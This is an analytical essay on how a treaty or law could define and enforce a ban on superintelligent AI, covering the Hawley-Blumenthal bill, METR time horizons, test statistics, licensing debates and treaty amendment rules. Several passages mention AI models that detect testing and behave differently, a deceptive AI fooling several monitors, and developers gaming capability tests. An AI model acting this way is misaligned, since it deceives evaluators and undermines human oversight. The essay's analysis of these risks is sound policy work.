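For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must test the model during development and before release, drawing out the model's capabilities as well as likely misusers could. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

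The Code therefore prescribes nearly every step but lets each company propose its own score. That can work when a regulator can question the company and demand changes. Under a treaty without such a regulator, companies in different countries could stop at very different points.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), defines superintelligence but does not ban it. The bill would instead require anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. Developers would have to hand over the code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer who refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

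The department would run classified tests, trying to get around safeguards with methods at least as good as those it expected real attackers to use. Where feasible, it would also arrange blind evaluations. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalizing the technology. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

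The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model. The ban on release applies only to developers who don't take part or who withhold information. In effect, the senators would collect evidence first and decide later what to forbid. This postpones the definition problem, but people who think superintelligence is close may not want to wait.

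Because the bill sets no pass mark, some of its loose wording is also harmless. The bill counts any system behaving contrary to its instructions as a "loss-of-control scenario", which would include a chatbot writing 300 words when asked for 200. Officials could record such cases without much trouble, but a treaty that banned every system that did this would ban all of them.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before they train a system or use it internally. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company. It may cover slightly more than MIRI suggests, because someone who takes steps to start a training run already counts as a developer, and officials could arguably request information at that point. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is a more serious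 weakness, because it might exempt many of Anthropic's recent models, which had mostly stayed within that limit by the company's own account in December 2026.

As of June 2026, Legisletter listed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to a committee in September 2025. But a broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office also has sections on an evaluation program and the obligation to participate, with the same titles as in this bill.

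### Time horizons

If a treaty did set a pass mark, it could be expressed in hours of human work. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon therefore measures difficulty rather than the model's speed, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

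METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then adjusts the model's tools and setup on a small set of practice tasks before running it six times on each task in a larger set. Finally, it fits a curve of this kind to the results:

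Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
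| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This model has a horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate but only 24 minutes at 80%. A treaty that set a threshold in hours without specifying the success rate would leave a fivefold ambiguity.

Recent horizon estimates are high and uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It released an update with much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

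Suppose a treaty banned models with a horizon of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 would probably have been legal, but the range for its horizon extends well past 40 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at the current pace. Two governments could therefore agree on the method and the limit but still disagree about whether a model was a year too advanced.

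Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR (2026) had only about 230, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and estimated that the choice of tasks alone often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Uncertainty about how long people take also matters. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

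Correcting an error in the analysis can change whether a model falls under the ban. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had raised its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 14.5 hours; the corrected figure was about 12. Under a treaty with a 13-hour limit, the correction would have changed the model's status from illegal to legal.

Equal increases in an AI system's time horizon don't represent equal increases in ability. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A limit of "ten times the current horizon" would be lenient or strict depending on the models' horizons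 when governments signed.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the test. By mid-2026, agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to write, according to a METR progress report (2026). The November update included work that depends more on judgment, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. A treaty limit would need an agreed list of tasks, and replacing tasks on the list would change what the limit measured. METR (2026) accepted a slight change of this kind when it enlarged its task set in January.

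The trend in time horizons is much more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Governments could reasonably use time horizons to judge how quickly they need to act, even if they could not rely on a single time horizon to convict a company.

### Scores close to the line

Simpler tests have the same trouble near a limit. Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can do at least half of a certain kind of task, and a model succeeds at 14 out of 30. Its score is 47%, so it seems to be legal. But 30 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the examiners could have chosen, and the usual formula for the uncertainty is:

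0.47 ± 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 30)

The 95% interval for the model's success rate is roughly 29% to 65%, so the model might be well below the threshold or well above it. Examiners would need about 860 tasks, nearly four times as many as METR had, to tell a model that succeeds 47% of the time from one that succeeds half the time.

Running the same tasks again often adds little information. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so for most of the tasks a second run would have given the same result as the first. Examiners need new tasks, and long ones are expensive because somebody has to pay a professional to do each one.

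Retests also give a developer more chances to score below the threshold. A model that can do 55% of all such tasks has a 23% chance of passing fewer than half of any 30. If the developer may take three tests with fresh tasks and keep the lowest score, the chance of getting below the threshold at least once is more than half. The treaty would have to fix the number of attempts and how to combine the results.

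The AI-research threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy raises a similar problem. One part of it would apply if a single year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Mowshowitz reported that METR's overall estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. A legal threshold of two would fall near the middle of that range. METR also based the earlier pace on March 2024 to October 2025 rather than 2018 to 2024, so its figure can't show whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold.

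### A test needs something to test

If a treaty forbids development, an evaluation that finds a banned capability in a finished model comes too late to prevent the violation. Someone has to predict the result while the project can still be stopped. A law about products avoids this problem, because a regulator can keep a finished model off the market.

Developers can make such predictions, but they are hard to rely on near a legal limit because scores can change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Someone who had predicted Astra's score by extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have approved its training.

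A company that wants to go ahead also has a reason to predict a low score. If the forecast is wrong, an inspector would struggle to show that it was dishonest. A treaty could reduce the temptation by letting inspectors make their own forecasts, but the inspectors would need the results of the company's smaller experiments, which are among its most valuable secrets.

### Tests that models outgrow

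Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though it could use tools, which makes the two figures less comparable. The test is approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Astra has saturated several tests, scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

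A legal limit can still work after models saturate the test it is based on. If the limit is 50%, a model that scores 100% has crossed it. But negotiators who wanted to permit Astra and forbid a much more capable model could not use ExploitBench, because both would get full marks.

Saturation also reveals when a test was a poor proxy for the harm. In 2025, a cautious negotiator might have proposed a score of 70% on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign of superintelligence. A model has since passed that score, and superintelligence has not arrived. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two ranked highest on its index of test scores.

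Finding harder tests in time is difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. That is a sensible expert opinion, but a rival government could reject it because it isn't a measurement.

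### Scores that are too low

A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, because somebody may later find a better way of using it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts. A test that allows one attempt will record 10%. If the attempts are independent, a test that allows 20 and counts any success will record 88%. The second figure describes the danger better, because a user who can recognize the right answer may be willing to try 20 times, but that test costs up to 20 times as much to run.

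Companies that sell AI usually want high scores, so they may train a model on material that closely resembles a famous test. The model's score then overstates what it can do on other tasks. A ban would give companies a reason to want low scores on the legal test and good performance for their customers. Similarly, American regulators revealed in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognize an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

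An AI model can get a misleading score even when its engineers are honest. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. If a test serves as a legal trigger, a reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one.

### Remedies and their costs

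Examiners could test a model at set points during training, so they would only need to predict its capabilities up to the next test. But METR says one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. During that time, either training continues or very expensive chips sit idle. Tests of a partly trained model may also fail to show how capable it will become, since developers teach many practical skills in the last stage.

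Negotiators can add a safety margin. Take the 40-hour limit again and suppose that inspectors test once a month. If horizons double every 3.6 months, ability grows by about 21% between tests. The human times could put the estimate off by a factor of 2.3 and the choice of tasks by a factor of two. To allow for all three at their worst, inspectors would have to stop a project at:

40 ÷ (1.21 × 2.3 × 2) ≈ 7 hours

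Opus 4.6 had passed that level by February 2026. A safety margin wide enough to satisfy supporters of a ban would also forbid models that people already use.

Outside evaluators reduce the developer's influence over the result, but they depend on the developer for access. METR tested Mythos 5 in June through the same kind of connection a customer might use. It has since come to see regular assessments of a whole company as more promising than testing one model at its release. Such assessments would suit a treaty better, because the most worrying model may be one the company never releases.

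The evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

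Her advice conflicts with another remedy, which is to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. METR keeps some of its tasks private and will run them on an outside provider's computers only if the provider retains no data. A government accused of breaking a treaty would want to see the questions its model had answered, and inspectors who revealed them would need a new set for the next case. The two sides could each write half of the questions and exchange digital fingerprints of them beforehand. This would prove that nobody had altered a question after seeing the model's answers, but not that the questions were fair.

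### METR's October 2026 review

An October 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much expert evaluators can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

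Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

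Better access does not necessarily produce a firmer answer, as the November review of automated research by METR showed.

For a ban, the reason for the October conclusion matters more than the conclusion itself. Jurkovic and colleagues could accept a poor argument about the models' aims because they thought the models' abilities were limited. Evidence of such limits has to come from capability tests, but one of the main models in Anthropic's report was Mythos 5, and METR had found no upper limit to its abilities in June, even with its hardest tasks.

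## Licensing, and who keeps the definitions up to date

A licensing law forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it beforehand, so a company would have to prove that its AI was safe. Under a ban on dangerous AI, a government would have to prove the danger. This difference matters when the evidence is unclear. METR's reviewers, for example, thought Anthropic's models probably posed a low risk, but they did not think the company had shown it. On that evidence, the company could continue under a ban but would have to stop under a licensing law.

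### What a license leaves to be defined

Traffic law works without an exact definition of a safe driver. It forbids driving on public roads without a license, which a police officer can check in a minute, and an examiner judges each learner. An AI law could similarly set a low threshold that officials can measure, such as MIRI's 10^22 FLOP, forbid everything above it without approval, and leave the hard judgments to case-by-case decisions.

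The threshold for requiring a licence can be much cruder than the boundary of a ban, because a harmless project above the threshold only has to apply and wait, whereas a ban would end it. But missing a dangerous project is as serious as it would be under a ban, because examiners never review a system that falls below the threshold.

Drafters also have to decide whether a company needs approval to train a model, use it internally, sell access to it or keep modifying it. American drug makers need approval in advance for a major change in how they make a medicine, but they can report minor changes afterward. An AI law would need a similar distinction, which would be hard to draw because a few days of post-training can change what a model is able to do.

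Finally, drafters have to define the safety standard that an applicant must meet, which involves much of the same difficulty as defining superintelligence.

Licensing was a popular proposal in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft published a similar plan that month. In July, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* as one way to enforce safety standards, and in September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal included it in a framework for legislation. Congress enacted none of this. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill that autumn kept licensing only as an option for later.

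### Tegmark and Ball on proving safety

Max Tegmark of FLI revived the idea in November 2025 as an answer to the problem of definition. In Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, began by objecting that a ban would need a statutory definition of superintelligence, which would probably forbid things people want. He imagined a system that has solved the open problems in mathematics, speeds up AI research, and is better at law and programming than any human. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks Tegmark feared.

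Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It would list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would have to persuade independent experts that its system would not cause these harms. If it couldn't, the experts would reject the application and tell the company to come back when it could.

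Tegmark compared this to the regulation of medicines after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop a drug that damages the kidneys, but a requirement to test for every side effect could stop both. He wrongly put the number of American victims at more than 100,000. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and fewer than 20 in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it.

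The true story is better evidence for licensing than Tegmark's version, because Kelsey only had to find that the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. She did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and she didn't have to define the harm she was preventing.

Ball answered that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials don't require proof that an airplane will never crash. They require positive statements about how the manufacturer manages risk and about the airplane's parts, for example that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. He asked what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything.

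Ball also expected the regulator's task to grow. Officials who began by considering the risk of human extinction would soon hear from people who wanted them to refuse any model that might eliminate jobs. He would not support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but the outcome wouldn't worry him, because he expected every justice to vote no. However, he thought a panel of unions and other interest groups voting on whether a model might do economic harm could block a very useful one.

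Ball is right that the vagueness moves from the ban into the safety standard. "Will not overthrow the government" is no easier to test in a license application than in a criminal trial, and Tegmark's list of harms is still an outcome-based definition, placed in a different part of the law. Vagueness may make a criminal ban unenforceable, but under licensing it leaves the applicant waiting for approval. That delay suits people who fear superintelligence, but a vague standard also gives officials a great deal of discretion.

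The debaters' estimates show how much that discretion matters. Tegmark put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe without further regulation at over 90%, and Ball put it at about 0.01%. If an agency had to refuse any project with a risk above 0.1%, officials who shared Ball's view might approve nearly everything, while those who shared Tegmark's would approve no superintelligence.

Tegmark's approach may therefore amount to a ban with a procedure for ending it. He and three students had calculated that a popular method for controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario, and an honest examiner could not license a system with that failure rate. Scher and colleagues reject licensing as the main safeguard because they think nobody, including a regulator, knows how to make such a system safe. Their draft relies on approval only for training runs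 below the threshold for its ban.

### Medicines, reactors and aircraft

Each of the industries in the debate licenses a different stage of the work and relies on different evidence:

| Product | What needs approval | Main evidence | Problem in applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Trials on people, then sale | Results from volunteers | A dangerous system might escape during the trial |
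| Nuclear reactor | Construction, then operation | Calculated failure rates and inspections | Nobody knows the failure rates of a model's parts |
| Airliner | Test flights, then commercial use | Standards for parts, ground tests and test flights | A model has no separate parts that engineers can certify one by one |

Reactor licensing is the closest match for a ban on development, because it applies before anyone builds the product. Tegmark said American law requires a company to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years, but that figure comes from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission guideline, not a statute.

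Engineers can make the calculation because they know how often valves and pumps fail. If a cooling system fails once in 100 years and its backup fails in one emergency out of 100, both will fail together about once in 10,000 years, provided the failures are independent. The failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not independent, because one tsunami disabled both the main and backup systems. An AI developer's safeguards could also fail together, since a deceptive AI able to fool one monitor might also fool the others.

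Medicine has a better answer to the lack of theory, because regulators can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works if it does well in trials. Those trials are safe for the public because one volunteer's side effects don't spread to other people. Testing an ordinary office agent with a few hundred customers would also be informative and not very dangerous, but testing a suspected superintelligence could itself cause a catastrophe.

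The line that decides which products enter a licensing system can fail in any industry. Ball mentioned a company that sells genetically engineered bacteria meant to prevent tooth decay. Users carry the bacteria for life and can pass them on by kissing. According to Ball, the company did not have to consult the FDA because the law classes the product as a probiotic. An AI developer would look for a similar category to avoid licensing.

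He also argued that approval systems preserve old assumptions. The FDA tests drugs on large groups of patients and looks at average results, which works poorly for treatments designed for one person's cancer. Companies that run large trials have an interest in keeping the system as it is. An AI agency created in 2027 might similarly keep examining single models long after developers had switched to large teams of agents.

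### The proposals of late 2026

The bill from Sanders and Casar adds a licensing system to its ban. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing advanced systems, and would need its final approval before releasing them to the public. A scientific and technical board would advise the department. Approval before release would come too late for a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory, so how well the scheme guards against superintelligence depends on the department's power to reject a plan.

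Anthropic's Dario Amodei has moved towards licensing by stages. In June 2026 he compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wrote that government should have their release "blocked or reversed" if they were not safe enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

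- risk assessments
- mandatory testing and auditing
- evaluators based inside the companies
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- control over the pace of the whole industry

Government agencies or licensed organizations would do the testing. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that officials could then block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

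A power to block is weaker than a license requirement, because a company can go ahead if officials are short of staff or can't agree. If it needed a license, it would have to wait. Amodei's plan also doesn't define "unacceptable risk". He opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", so he presumably expects most projects to pass.

Amodei's speed limit is more concrete. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). He said the company might lengthen it.

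The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI can do the research. Suppose each model builds its successor from start to finish, but can begin only after the wait. The number of generations in a year would then be:

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

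A 90-day wait makes a moderate difference at the slowest pace and a huge one at the fastest, when a runaway process would be most worrying. It limits how often models improve but not by how much, so a single generation could still improve by a dangerous amount.

The rule also needs a definition of a new model. Amodei would apply the wait to models "with significantly greater capabilities", a phrase people could dispute in the same way as "greatly accelerate". A company could release many small improvements and call none of them significant.

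OpenAI made a related proposal the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and Brockman wanted shared limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The thresholds would work like a series of licenses, but defining them would again require a comparison with human ability.

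### Who benefits from the rules

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that testing and auditing impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses adapting many small models for their own use could not. He also objected to a 10^25 FLOP threshold as a burden on small developers.

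The argument about costs is sound. If an application cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, but a company with revenue of $10 million would spend half its revenue. But the number of small companies facing that cost depends on the threshold for requiring a license. Amodei wrote about frontier models, and most businesses that adapt a small model would never work with anything close to one. The law would still need to settle whether an adapted copy of a licensed model requires its own license. As VandeHei and Allen noted, safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

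Other critics distrust Amodei for almost the opposite reason. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responded to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for slower development. Karpf welcomed the essay's criticism of commercial races, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the current one and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei has since written that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

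An honest agency can still come to depend on the companies it regulates. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would have even more trouble finding experts who don't work for an applicant.

Congress would also have to decide whether a federal license replaces state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would let the federal government block models but would override state AI laws. Amodei prefers a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). With a single national license, one mistaken approval would apply in every state. If states could add requirements, a state regulator might catch the mistake, but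 a company might need many approvals for the same model.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies. The rules could apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a set amount, which an auditor can check without deciding how capable any model is. Governments already supervise banks as whole institutions instead of approving each loan.

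Ball did not intend this as a licensing system. He told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". But a licensing law could use the same threshold. A company could escape a rule about models by keeping a model secret, dividing its work among a thousand agents or splitting a training run into small ones, but it could not escape a company-wide rule in these ways.

A California bill, SB 27, combines the two approaches. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for that research. They would also have to wait a set time after changing a frontier model's parameters before using the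 model to automate research. In the meantime, they could test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work.

Under this wording, nobody has to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable, because any change to the parameters restarts the waiting period. A company's records should show when the last change happened. A rival laboratory might still buy access to the model during that period and use it for research, unless the law stopped customers from doing so.

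A spending threshold would miss a small company that had found a much cheaper method or distilled a rival's model. The same amount of money also buys more research in a country with lower salaries, and governments don't publish accounts for secret military projects. Drafters would have to count subsidiaries' spending together so that a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting up.

The company-based approach determines which companies must obey the rules but not what they may build, so a treaty would still need a safety standard or a ban for those companies.

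### When two countries license differently

If American and Chinese agencies each issued their own licenses, a developer could take a rejected project to the more lenient country. Even careful, independent agencies would cause trouble if a license from any of them were enough. Suppose each agency wrongly approves 10% of dangerous projects and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

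| Rule | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Harmless projects that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One national agency decides | 10% | 10% |
| Approval from either of two agencies is enough | 19% | 1% |
| Both agencies must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Approval from any of ten agencies is enough | 65% | Almost none |

MIRI's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run makes sense if letting a dangerous project through is much worse than stopping a harmless one. Requiring both approvals helps less if the inspectors rely on the same tests and so make the same mistakes. Either government could also refuse a rival's project for commercial reasons and call it a safety decision.

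Robert Trager and colleagues suggested another arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organization would certify countries instead of companies or models:

1. The organization would set minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. Each country would write those standards into its own law, license its companies and enforce the rules.
3. The organization would check whether the country's system met the standards.
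4. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them AI chips.

Aviation already has part of this system. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks how well governments supervise air safety, while national authorities license the airlines and aircraft. Governments would accept such checks more readily than foreign inspectors in every laboratory. National laws could also differ in wording, as long as they met the same minimum standard.

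But the international organization would have to define an adequate licensing system, and a country with excellent laws could still grant every application. Auditors would need to review some individual decisions, which would again involve the companies' secrets. Trade penalties also work slowly and might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory in a fully certified country could build the forbidden system.

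The 737 MAX shows how countries manage when their regulators disagree. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did in March 2019, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, more than two years after American regulators cleared it. Each country could protect its passengers by keeping the aircraft out of its airspace. A superintelligence treaty would need at least a common minimum standard, because a country could not rely on its borders to keep out a superintelligence that another had licensed.

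### Who changes the numbers

Somebody will have to update whatever definition the negotiators choose, and existing laws handle this in different ways. The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53 every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. California's method is slower but keeps the decision with elected lawmakers.

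A treaty has no parliament above it, so the parties have to agree in advance on how much they will delegate. In MIRI's proposed treaty, Article III creates the technical body, which updates definitions such as the FLOP thresholds. Article XIII lets the body test new models securely to find out whether the thresholds are still low enough. Under Article XIV, the body can revise most definitions and methods, but fundamental changes require an amendment by consensus of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. All the parties would review the treaty every three years.

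The technical body's ordinary revisions would stand unless either of the two governments vetoed them. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change key thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, which would require both governments' agreement. A developer whose project became illegal under an emergency change might therefore wait 30 days for the change to lapse.

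Two older treaties give individual governments less power to block a change:

| Procedure | What it can change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, ordinary revision | Most definitions, including FLOP thresholds | The United States or China |
| MIRI's draft, emergency revision | Key thresholds, for 30 days | Nobody at first; either government can prevent an extension |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, simplified procedure | Technical matters, including the schedules | Any member can force a decision by the full conference, where a two-thirds majority is enough if consensus fails |
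| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Cuts in substances the treaty already covers | More than a third of the countries voting, or half of either the developed or the developing countries voting |

The chemical convention's procedure is slow. After a member proposes a change, the executive council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, members have another 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days later. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Novichok agents in October 2018, but because of an objection the change did not take effect until June 2020. The delay did little harm because the convention's general definition already banned the agents as weapons. A FLOP limit would have no such backup unless the treaty also included a general ban that the parties were willing to apply.

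The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent for tightening a numerical limit. The 1987 treaty required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Such adjustments bind every member, even those that voted against them, without a new round of ratification. In practice, the parties have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because the possibility of a vote discourages lone holdouts.

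This quick procedure applies only to chemicals the treaty already covers. To restrict HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, the parties needed an amendment. They agreed on it in 2016, and the United States ratified it in 2022. An AI treaty with the same two procedures could lower its FLOP limit quickly but might need years to add a limit on inference or on teams of agents.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, each FLOP achieves about 9% more after 30 days and 27 times as much after three years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, each FLOP achieves about 21% more after 30 days and a thousand times as much after three years. A 30-day emergency power is therefore quick enough for ordinary progress, but a veto that froze MIRI's limit until the next three-year review could leave it far too high. By then, a legal run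 of 10^24 FLOP might do what took between 2.7 × 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP when governments signed the treaty.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council because a treaty is faster to change when fewer governments have to agree. That is true when the United States and China both want the change. If one of them has found a more efficient training method, it has a reason to block any reduction in the limit, and the other may not learn why. The technical body would keep details of its tests secret by default, so smaller countries would have even less evidence to judge whether a veto was reasonable.

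Without the veto, neither government is likely to sign a treaty that lets foreign officials close its most valuable industry by majority vote. If one did sign and then lost an important vote, it could withdraw with the 12 months' notice that MIRI's draft requires. A stricter limit would achieve little if either of the two most important countries refused to sign or withdrew because of it.

Negotiators could keep the veto but change what happens when the governments disagree. The treaty could lower the FLOP limit by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to leave it alone, so neither could stop the reductions on its own. The original Montreal Protocol had a timetable of cuts for similar reasons. The reductions would roughly offset efficiency gains if efficiency tripled each year, but if it grew more slowly, the ban would become steadily stricter than intended. The limit on undeclared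 chips would have to fall as well.
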